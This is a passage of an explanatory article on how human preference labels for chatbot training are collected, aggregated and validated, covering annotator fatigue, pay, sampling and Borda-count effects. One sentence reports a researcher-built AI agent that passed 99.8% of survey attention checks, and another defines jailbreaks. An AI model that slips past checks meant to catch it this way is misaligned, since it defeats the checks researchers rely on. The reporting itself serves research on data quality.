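| Hate speech for up to 50 tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for up to 50 tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Annotators marked the fewest tweets on the single screen, perhaps because ticking two boxes took more effort than ticking one. In the last two versions, they marked more tweets for whichever question came first. Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators may have been tired by the second batch. Order had a larger effect in an earlier experiment that the paper describes, where annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

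These earlier findings are about single tweets, and a comparison of two chatbot answers could be less sensitive. But labelling projects often ask several questions at once. OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators, for instance, gave each answer an overall score and other labels. Asking "Is this harmful?" before "How good is it?" may therefore produce different scores than asking them in the reverse order.

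The texts an annotator has just read may also affect their next rating. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported that several very subjective texts in a row led them to score the next one as less subjective. Similarly, a mildly rude answer might seem polite after five abusive ones.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) used streaks of identical labels to look for signs of tiredness. The average streak grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the first batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh, and the increase was clearest for two of the three annotators. Streaks alone are weak evidence, because they also depend on the texts. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average streak is 1.5. If one label instead applies to 60% of texts and the others to 20% each, the average is 1.8, even for an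 alert annotator. But agreement also fell most in the batches where streaks grew longer, which makes tiredness a more plausible explanation.

Redesigning the screen doesn't always raise agreement between annotators. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) studied six trained annotators who were paid a daily wage regardless of how much they completed. They first picked the best of five summaries, then switched to a new screen where they could highlight words and rank as many of the top summaries as they liked. Average agreement fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46, then rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items. Because the task became harder when the screen changed, the pilot can't show whether the new screen or the harder task caused the drop.

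All six annotators told the researchers that highlighting was useful, but one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that annotators may have felt they had to praise the tool to keep their jobs. Worry about their jobs could also affect their labels if they think the company hopes for a particular result.

A newer test had better results. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a screen that breaks each answer into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two answers. They asked 160 crowdworkers to choose the more helpful of two answers from Anthropic's dataset, for five pairs on an ordinary screen and five on the new one. People matched Anthropic's original label 66.3% of the time on the new screen, compared with 61.6% on the ordinary one (p = 0.03), but took 18 seconds longer.

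Shi and colleagues call these matches "accuracy", but Anthropic's labels came from other crowdworkers, so the result shows only that the new screen brought people's choices closer to those of earlier annotators. It does not show whether those choices better reflected people's own considered opinions. With only ten pairs, the result might not hold for other conversations. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a list of claims is poorly suited to judging tone or style. An annotator who cares about kindness could lose much of the information they would use to judge it.

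### What a pair of answers can reveal

A comparison can reveal a preference only about something that differs between the two answers. Suppose an annotator's score for an answer is *a* times its candour plus *b* times its humour. The difference in scores, which determines the choice in the Bradley-Terry formula, is then

r_A − r_B = a × (difference in candour) + b × (difference in humour)

If both answers in every pair are equally funny, the last term is always zero, so the labels contain no information about *b*. An annotator who loves jokes and one who hates them would make the same picks. If the more candid answer is always funnier by the same amount, the labels contain information only about the sum *a* + *b*.

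In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use this idea to distinguish two kinds of preferences in a dataset. *Measurable* preferences are about features that vary within the dataset's pairs, and *expressed* preferences are about features that predict which answer people picked. They studied seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network to represent the difference between two answers using a few of 32 features, and had a language model describe each feature. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

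The way answers were generated affected what the labels could measure. Annotators for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with a controversial subject. Community Alignment's came from one model told to produce answers with diverse values, and they differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. PRISM's labels would therefore be a poor source on whether people prefer frugal advice, however many people took part.

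The expressed preferences also varied between datasets. In HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's 2022 data, answers that complied with violent or illegal requests won 14 percentage points less often than answers that refused. On Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Movva and colleagues checked examples and found that the refusals were mostly appropriate responses to toxic requests.

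Anthropic's annotators and Arena's voters answered different questions, so they could have produced opposite labels even with identical values. Anthropic asked annotators in its harm task which answer was more harmful, not which they liked, and the public dataset records the other answer as chosen. Arena voters say which answer is better, usually after writing the request themselves, and few people make a request hoping to be refused. To find out whether Anthropic's annotators valued safety more than Arena's voters did, researchers would have to show both groups the same pairs and ask both questions.

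A reward model learns this pattern whatever its cause. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which this feature was strongest, the model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%).

Even a strong expressed preference can be misleading about values. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the conversations and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what people had asked. Someone who cares about the climate may still prefer a cake recipe that doesn't mention it.

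The method's features captured only about two-thirds of the predictive signal that an ordinary reward model captures, and they correlate with people's choices but may not explain them. An annotator who seems to like headings may really like the well-organised answers that tend to have them.

### How long annotators take

The time people spend on a label varies widely. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. The median time was 5.2 minutes a pair, but individual medians ranged from 108 seconds to almost seven minutes. Reading both stories in 108 seconds requires a speed of 500 words a minute, about twice the usual adult speed, and leaves no time for judging.

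Fast work isn't always careless. One quick annotator in that study was a professional reader, and removing this person's labels changed the results about as much as removing a much slower annotator's. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that a quick choice can also signal a strong preference. It draws on a psychological model in which people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold and then choose. In a simple version, if *v* is how strongly the evidence favours answer A and *a* is the amount of evidence a person requires, choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward gap of 2*av*. A larger *v* makes the choice both faster and more predictable. A deadline would make people settle for less evidence. If someone normally picks A 75% of the time and a deadline halves *a*, the gap falls from 1.10 to 0.55 and they pick A 63% of the time. On this model, hurrying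 makes labels noisier but doesn't change which answer the person picks more often. Krosnick's account suggests something worse, because people who take shortcuts may all take the same one, such as picking the longer answer.

To decide between these predictions, researchers would need to give random groups of annotators different amounts of time to compare the same chatbot answers. Such tests are hard to find, so most claims about rushed preference labels are inferred from other tasks. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), researchers raised a time limit from 60 to 90 seconds after workers complained that they couldn't finish reading. Accuracy improved very slightly, and the results of a further increase to 120 seconds didn't suggest that time was the main problem. But those questions had correct answers, and the workers had passed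 a demanding screening test.

Commercial raters often describe tighter limits. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cites Bloomberg reporting that people checking answers from Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a September 2025 Guardian report on a Gemini rater whose time limit had fallen from 30 minutes a task to 15. The rater had to read, fact-check and rate answers of around 500 words.

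Fifteen minutes is enough to read two such answers but may not be enough to check their facts. A tighter limit should therefore reduce the reliability of labels about accuracy more than that of labels about tone. This is also an inference, since raters' complaints don't show how their labels would have differed with more time.

### Pay and working conditions

Hourly pay for training AI now varies widely. Recruiters offer civil rights lawyers up to $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, lists advertised rates in law, medicine and finance in early December 2026, from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. Google's early "super raters" earned $28 to $32 an hour and later recruits earned $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding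 Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

Ordinary data workers report much lower pay. The union group AWU-CWA and the advocacy organisation TechEquity surveyed 160 of them in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median paid week was 29 hours. About a quarter also spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who waited eight unpaid hours would earn $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

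In one survey, more than half of the workers who received time estimates said these were often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they had too little training for. The percentages may not hold for the whole workforce, because organisations that campaign for better conditions ran the survey and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer it. Many respondents also did data work other than comparing chatbot answers.

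Individual accounts show how these conditions could encourage satisficing. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes a system that timed tasks and reassigned them if the worker took too long. Salomons calls this a "crazy reverse incentive" for work that needs accuracy. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), describes a writer, Katya, who took work through the data company Mercor. Her first project stopped after two days. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting. She accepted, and rated chatbot conversations until she had to sleep. Her tasks included judging whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. An annotator in that position has good reason to work fast and avoid asking questions, though Katya's story can't show whether her labels were worse as a result.

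*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) tested an extra incentive on about half of 307 people and concluded that clear rules and higher pay both increase performance. The researchers measured performance by the share of correct answers, but many preference questions have no correct answer for a bonus to reward.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) develops a theory of such bonuses for preference labels. It multiplies the reward gap by the annotator's commitment, which is 1 for a fully committed annotator and 0 for one who clicks at random. The developer hides "golden questions" with known answers among the others and ties pay to how annotators answer them. This gives annotators a reason to read carefully, as long as they can't tell which questions are golden.

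The scheme suits factual questions, such as which answer names the right president. For a question of taste, the "known" answer can only be what the developer or most other annotators prefer. Suppose an annotator likes poem A but thinks 70% of others prefer poem B. A five-cent bonus for matching another annotator is worth 3.5 cents on average if they pick B and 1.5 cents if they pick A. The bonus would pay them to predict other people's taste. Agreement would rise, which would look like an improvement in quality.

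### When a chatbot does the labelling

An annotator who wants to finish quickly can ask a chatbot which answer is better. The label then reflects the annotator's own standard only if they check the chatbot's choice against it.

The best-known early estimate of how many crowd workers use language models comes from a writing task. Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognise AI-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Their follow-up study with colleagues on another platform, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the share at around 30%. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to copy text cut that share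 by about half.

A later estimate relies on self-reports. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025) found that 34% of participants on a research platform said they had used a language model to help with open-ended survey questions. None of these figures applies directly to preference labels. Clicking on one of two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so people are less tempted to use a model, but reading two long answers can still take several minutes.

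AI use is also harder to detect in a click than in a paragraph, because a click has no writing style to analyse. Hidden test questions catch people who click at random, but a good language model will usually answer them correctly. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completed surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

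A developer also couldn't easily detect AI labels by comparing them with human ones. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with the majority of three people 60.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for a fourth person. Telling those rates apart reliably would take well over a thousand labels from one annotator. Some companies monitor workers' computers instead. Salomons and Katya both had to install surveillance software, which may reveal a chatbot in another window but not one on a phone.

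If annotators pass some of their labelling to a chatbot that tends to favour the same kinds of answer, the chatbot's labels can reverse a majority. A habit that annotators share can also do this, but random labels can't. For example, if people pick the longer of two answers 40% of the time when they judge for themselves, but pass 30% of the labels to a chatbot that picks it 90% of the time, the longer answer wins with 55% of the labels.

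## Whose labels they are and what an average of them means

Even a label that accurately records an annotator's opinion doesn't show what anyone else thinks. To conclude that "people" prefer something, a researcher needs annotators who resemble those people and a way of combining labels that still shows how the annotators differ.

### From a sample to a population

A claim about people should specify the population it describes, such as adults in India or everyone who uses chatbots. Coverage is the share of that population who could have taken part. A project that requires English doesn't cover people who don't speak it. Selection determines which of the covered people end up giving labels, and it distorts the results if those people choose differently from how the rest would have chosen.

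In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list of the population, so they know each person's chance of selection and can calculate how large the random error is likely to be. The result can still be distorted if some people refuse to take part. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up, and nobody knows how likely any given person was to join. The contractors, crowdworkers and Arena voters described so far all opted in.

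A large sample doesn't correct for poor selection. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postcard ballots from its readers and from people listed in telephone directories and car registrations. It predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states.

Weighting can correct some imbalances in who the annotators are. Suppose half of a population are graduates, and 70% of graduates but only 50% of non-graduates prefer answer A, so 60% of the population prefer it. If graduates make up 80% of the annotators, the unweighted figure is 66%. Counting each graduate as 0.625 of a person and each non-graduate as 2.5 people restores the figure to 60%. However, 1,000 annotators weighted this way are only about as informative as 640 from a balanced sample.

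Weighting works only if the non-graduates who took part choose as other non-graduates would. If the participating non-graduates are unusually keen on technology and 65% of them prefer A, the weighted estimate is 67.5%. Weighting also can't correct for the absence of a group that nobody recruited.

### The annotators behind three datasets

Meta's Community Alignment is the largest public attempt to collect preference labels from a broad range of people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares it with PRISM and Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

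| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Average comparisons per annotator | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Demographically balanced subset | None | 473 people in the US and UK | 2,215 people in five countries |
| Links each label to a person | No | Yes | Yes |

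Labels from one person tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information about a population than the same number from different people. If each person gives m labels, and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same person, then n labels are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.05, HH-RLHF would be equivalent to about 2,300 independent labels and PRISM to about 14,600, although PRISM has less than a sixth as many comparisons. The real correlation depends on the question. The formula also overstates the figure for HH-RLHF because it assumes that everyone contributed equally, when most of the dataset's labels came from 28 people.

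For Community Alignment, a labelling company recruited people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. They chose among four answers at a time, with instructions to "rely solely on your own opinion" and to ignore what the company might value. Lily Zhang and colleagues wanted annotators who matched each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, ethnicity and education, but the labelling company couldn't recruit them. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call.

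The researchers ran a second round of recruitment and then selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The balancing barely changed the mix of education levels. In the United States, 42% of all annotators had at least started a graduate degree, compared with 41% of the balanced subset. All annotators needed basic English, even those labeling answers in Hindi or Portuguese. The researchers warn against treating the subsets as fully representative.

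They also commissioned a separate survey of 15,000 people from the polling company YouGov, which matched each country's sample on education and region as well. YouGov generally draws on panels of volunteers, so the sample is representative only to the extent that the volunteers make the same choices as similar people who never signed up. The survey is still much better evidence about national populations than the other datasets here.

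Survey participants chose between answers to everyday requests. The researchers had selected some of these answers because they expressed opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. People differed widely within each country, but these value dimensions explained little of the difference between countries.

The answers need to be representative too, since labelers can't show a preference for something that no answer offers. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average across models, included an answer with traditional values. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

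### Four causes of disagreement

Better sampling brings in people who disagree, and their disagreements can have very different causes. One prompt in the MultiPref dataset asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says that physical discipline isn't acceptable, and the other lists some methods. Suppose two annotators choose differently. There are at least four possible reasons:

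- **Error.** One of them misread an answer or clicked on the wrong one.
- **Ambiguity.** One took "physically discipline" to mean hitting, and the other took it to mean a firm hold on the lead.
- **Different readings of the task.** One thinks a helpful answer does what the user asked, and the other thinks it does what is good for the user.
- **Different values.** They understood everything the same way but disagree about whether it is wrong to hit an animal.

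Only the last is a disagreement about values. A researcher could separate the causes by showing the pair again later, rewriting the prompt to remove the ambiguity, and asking both annotators what they took "helpful" to mean. If they still disagree, a difference in values becomes the more likely explanation, although the annotators may also believe different things about what works on dogs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes of disagreement between annotators in two datasets with several labels per pair. After setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that annotators favoured different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in Nvidia's HelpSteer2. They sorted samples of these pairs into ten categories, and a pair could belong to several.

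| Some of the categories | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Michael Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotator error. Their examples make this plausible, but their method couldn't have detected much error, because they inferred the causes by reading the answers and none of their ten categories covered careless clicking. They also categorized only pairs on which people disagreed, so the figures don't show whether differences in length are less common when people agree.

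Even the 39% could arise without differences in taste. If four annotators each picked answer A 90% of the time, at least one would disagree with the others on 34% of pairs. The 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other are stronger evidence of different tastes. But the categories suggest that many of the disagreements are about presentation, which is weak evidence of a conflict between values.

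Reward models can hide such splits. Michael Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 scores. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed which was better, and by 0.86 when most of them called a tie. When annotators strongly favoured opposite answers, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether the items, the annotators or the form of the task caused disagreement. They took 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data and asked 33 computer science students to rate each answer on its own and, at another time, to choose between the two. Two students labelled each pair, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

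The students mostly disagreed about different items in the two tasks, which is not what we would expect if some items were simply hard to judge. The overlap between the two sets of strongly disputed items was 0.25, where 1 would mean the sets were identical. The students also weren't very consistent with themselves. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched the same student's direct choice 60% of the time, about as often as two different students made the same choice (59%).

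Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items, and that the two tasks may measure different things. The experiment supports the claim that few items are disputed under every design. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the task's form, because no student did the same task twice, and with only two students per item, the disputed set would change between rounds by chance alone. The overlap between the two sets was higher than the 0.11 or so expected if they were unrelated, so the items did matter somewhat.

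### Consistent answers to a different question

Differences in how people interpret a task are especially troublesome when the interpretations differ between groups. Suppose Italian annotators take "helpful" to mean "does what I asked" and Brazilian annotators take it to mean "is good for me". A comparison of their labels would then mix differences in language with differences in values.

Psychologists call the condition that rules this out measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) gives a definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

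P(response | value, group) = P(response | value)

In other words, once we know how much someone values honesty, learning which group they belong to shouldn't change our prediction of their response.

Nobody can observe the value directly, so researchers ask several questions that should all reflect it and fit a model to each group:

response = intercept + loading × value + noise

The loading is how strongly the response depends on the value, and the intercept is the response of someone at the zero point of the value scale. The researchers fit the model once with separate loadings and intercepts for each group, and once with the same ones for all groups. If the second model fits significantly worse, they reject invariance.

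Suppose two groups value candour equally, averaging 5 on a ten-point scale. People in one group rate a blunt answer at 20 + 6 × value out of 100, and people in the other, who use higher numbers for everything, rate it at 35 + 6 × value. The average ratings are 50 and 65, so the second group wrongly appears to value candour more. The multiplier, called the loading, is 6 in both groups, which psychologists call metric invariance, so a 12-point gap between two people in the same group implies a difference of 2 on the value scale, whichever group they are in. If the second group's loading were zero, its ratings wouldn't measure how much people value candour at all.

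A researcher using preference labels could show both groups several pairs of answers in which one is more candid. If the groups make similar choices on medicine, money and work but differ sharply on criticism of a parent, the pair about the parent probably means something different to each group.

The test can fail if one group reads "helpful" differently in *every* pair, because all its responses may then shift together and look just like a real difference in values. Reliability checks don't catch this either, since an annotator can misread the word the same way every time. To find out which question annotators are answering, researchers have to ask them or change the wording.

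When a developer pools answers to different questions, the resulting reward model can make trade-offs that no annotator was asked about. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harm, but neither group was asked how to weigh one against the other. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity and reading of the instructions. They trained reward models on each part of HH-RLHF and on both together, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for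 the combined model.

### Two populations with the same labels

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same reward gap whether everyone picks answer A over answer B 75% of the time, or three quarters of people always pick A and one quarter always pick B. If each person labels the pair only once, the labels are equally likely in both cases, so they are not evidence for one over the other.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this result that also covers people who favour neither answer. The table adds a population of this kind and shows what extra questions would reveal.

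| Population | Labels for A | Two people disagree | One person answers differently the second time | Would say "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 75% of the time | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three quarters always pick A, one quarter never do | 75% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Half always pick A, half have no preference and pick at random | 75% | 37.5% | 25% | 50% |

Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, which gives a good estimate of how people split on those prompts. But asking more people doesn't help distinguish between the rows of the table, while asking the same people twice can. If ten people each repeat their first choice, the likelihood ratio in favour of the second population over the first is (1/0.625)¹⁰, or about 110. A single person who switches would rule out the second population as described.

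Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two kinds of disagreement, 37.5 points in the second row and 12.5 in the third, measures how much people's lasting tendencies differ. Letting people choose neither answer then shows how many lack a preference. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's tendencies. This assumption fails if someone remembers a random first answer and repeats it, which would look like a firm opinion. The researchers tested the method only on simulated data, and they don't claim that every lasting disagreement is about values. Someone who always misreads "helpful" in the same way would also disagree consistently.

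The best response depends on the population. In the first, a developer who wants to serve everyone can simply favour A. In the second, doing so would consistently disappoint a quarter of users, who might be better served by a model that adapts to them. In the third, favouring A would suit half the users and make no difference to the rest.

### Pooled labels and the Borda count

With more than two answers, a single reward model can contradict the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when hidden context affects labels, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers.

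If annotators compare every pair equally often, fitting minimizes the loss by matching each answer's predicted number of wins to its actual number. An answer with more total wins therefore gets a higher score, whichever opponents it beat.

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
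| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A wins a majority against each of the others, so it is a Condorcet winner in voting theory. But B has the highest Borda count, so it gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, though only 40% of annotators prefer B to A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda voting that RLHF inherits.

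B may still be a sensible choice, since nobody ranks it last. But the result depends on C, which is a more serious problem for anyone inferring preferences. If the developer had left C out, A would have come first with the same annotators. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising one answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this dependence, so a reward model's ranking partly reflects which answers the developer chose to include.

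Borda counts also don't reflect how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises applicants to US colleges, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students. Suppose including the information lowers the benefit by one point for 80% of users and raises it by ten points for the other 20%. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but 80% of the labels go against including it.

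### When an average is worth having

Pooled labels can estimate a population's average choice even if they don't describe each individual. If the annotators represent the population, 75% of labels for A is a good estimate of how often its members would pick A in that task, whichever row of the table describes them.

The average *strength* of preference, which would settle the Pell Grant case, is harder to recover. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that standard training ranks answers correctly by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. This assumption may be roughly true for small differences in taste, but it is false for the Pell Grant, where the departures are large for one answer and come from one group. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking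 by average benefit from comparisons alone.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. They measure each person's benefit from 0 to 1, assume that individuals choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, and use a number β for how sharply choices respond to benefit. If each person makes one comparison, then for any training method there is some population in which the best possible average benefit exceeds the one achieved by a factor of at least

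(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

When β is 1, people with the strongest possible preference pick their favourite 73% of the time, and the factor is 1.08. When β is 5, they pick it 99% of the time, and the factor is 2.5. The factor grows as choices become more consistent because strong and overwhelming preferences then look the same. These factors describe worst cases, so they don't show how much a typical dataset loses. If training doesn't penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, the loss from Borda ranking stays within a limit that depends on β. That limit partly supports the defender, but ordinary RLHF includes the penalty, and the loss can then be far larger.

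Response times might supply the missing information, since people tend to choose faster when they care more. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and times together can recover the average preference even if each anonymous person chooses only once. Their main result assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing. They tested the method on simulations and on choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, where there is little to read. Chatbot answers take longer to read, so slow readers could look like people with weak preferences.

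An average is most useful to someone who has to make one decision for everybody. Shirali and colleagues argue that if a single model has to serve all users and can't tell them apart, the average reward is the natural target. Choices reveal only differences between a person's rewards, so a rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off group" would depend on an arbitrary zero point for each group. A single standard may also be better than personalisation on matters of truth or safety.

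An average is much less useful as a description of what people value. Gölz and colleagues call a pooled reward model a "mythical" user, and this user may resemble nobody. If half of a population wants religious comfort after a death and half wants secular advice, the average user has no preference between them. A researcher describing people's values should report the split.

Anyone who reports an average also has to decide how much weight to give each person. Pooling all the labels weights people by how many they gave. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. Weighting annotators equally would give India a third of the weight, because a third of the annotators lived there. Weighting the five countries equally would give it a fifth, and weighting them by population would give it about two thirds.

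## Whether labels match what the same people say and do elsewhere

Suppose an annotator usually picks the more candid of two answers. Those choices are stronger evidence that they value candour if they also call it important in a survey, and even stronger if they still favour candid answers two years later. The survey tests convergent validity (agreement with other measures of the same thing), and the later choices test predictive validity.

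### What makes agreement informative

Agreement between measures is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), language models answered survey questions about paying a tax. Different statistical methods gave consistent results, but this was a weak test because they all analyzed the same answers. The results matched less well when the researchers asked for the highest acceptable tax instead of a yes-or-no vote.

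The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter test in 1959. Measures of one trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. Suppose annotators' survey scores for candour correlate at 0.2 with their picks of candid answers, but at 0.6 with their survey scores for humour. The survey may then mostly reflect how people use its scale.

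Weak agreement is also ambiguous, because noise in either measure lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and each measure has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation is only 0.36.

Comparing labels from different projects is harder still. Harvey and colleagues call it nearly impossible for most annotated data, because projects define the same concept differently or not at all. They cite a review of negation datasets, which found that a third had no annotation guidelines. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by collecting all the measures from the same people.

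### What PRISM participants said they wanted

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM for this kind of comparison. In late 2023, they recruited its 1,500 participants, all English speakers, through the research platform Prolific. Before talking to any model, participants wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave and a few more about their own values. They also used sliders to rate how important it was that a model be factual, safe, creative and so on.

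Most participants then held six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something they valued, and two were about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". After each conversation, they rated how well their favourite opening answer had performed on the qualities from the survey, and how much each quality explained their choice.

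The reasons people gave correlated only weakly with their earlier survey answers. For example, someone who had called safety very important wouldn't necessarily give safety as a reason for choosing an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations:

- People may struggle to say what they want in general, or may say what they think researchers want to hear.
- Someone may care about safety but find none of the answers safe.
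- Their conversations may never have raised a question of safety.
- They may have enjoyed talking to an "anti-woke" model during the study, despite caring about safety.

If people told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, the mismatch comes from inaccurate survey answers. If no conversation raised a safety issue, the survey and the labels could both be accurate, but the labels contain no information about how much people value safety.

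The survey answers also varied little, which limits how strongly they could correlate with anything else. The average importance was about 90 out of 100 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality. Both sides of the comparison are also self-reports, so the weak correlation doesn't show that people's *ratings* conflicted with their stated preferences. People's reasons correlated strongly with how well they thought their favourite answer had performed, except on safety. But they gave those two sets of scores one after the other, on similar sliders, about the same answer.

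### Comparing the survey with the ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority in the survey also rewarded it more in their ratings. They used 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 PRISM participants. Because many participants put several sliders near the top, the researchers measured how important each quality was relative to the person's other slider settings.

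The result depended on how each quality was measured. The first measures were features that a program can calculate, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety, or the frequency of numbers and capitalised words for factuality. When a priority was one standard deviation higher, the weight on the matching feature was higher by an average of 0.09 rating points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

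They also measured each quality by how highly other participants had scored the model that wrote the answer, and the corresponding increase was 0.93 points. When they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, the average was −0.06.

People who said factuality mattered to them tended to favour models that others found factual. This is good evidence that the survey and the ratings partly measure the same thing. The mismatched pairings make it unlikely that general enthusiasm explains the match. The calculated features were poor substitutes for what people perceive. For instance, the frequency of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual participants found an answer.

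The match is weak, though. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points, and the survey had no question about length. The models' scores on different qualities were also highly correlated (0.92 on average). When Chen and colleagues removed the effect of each model's general quality, the increase fell from 0.93 to 0.29 points but remained statistically significant.

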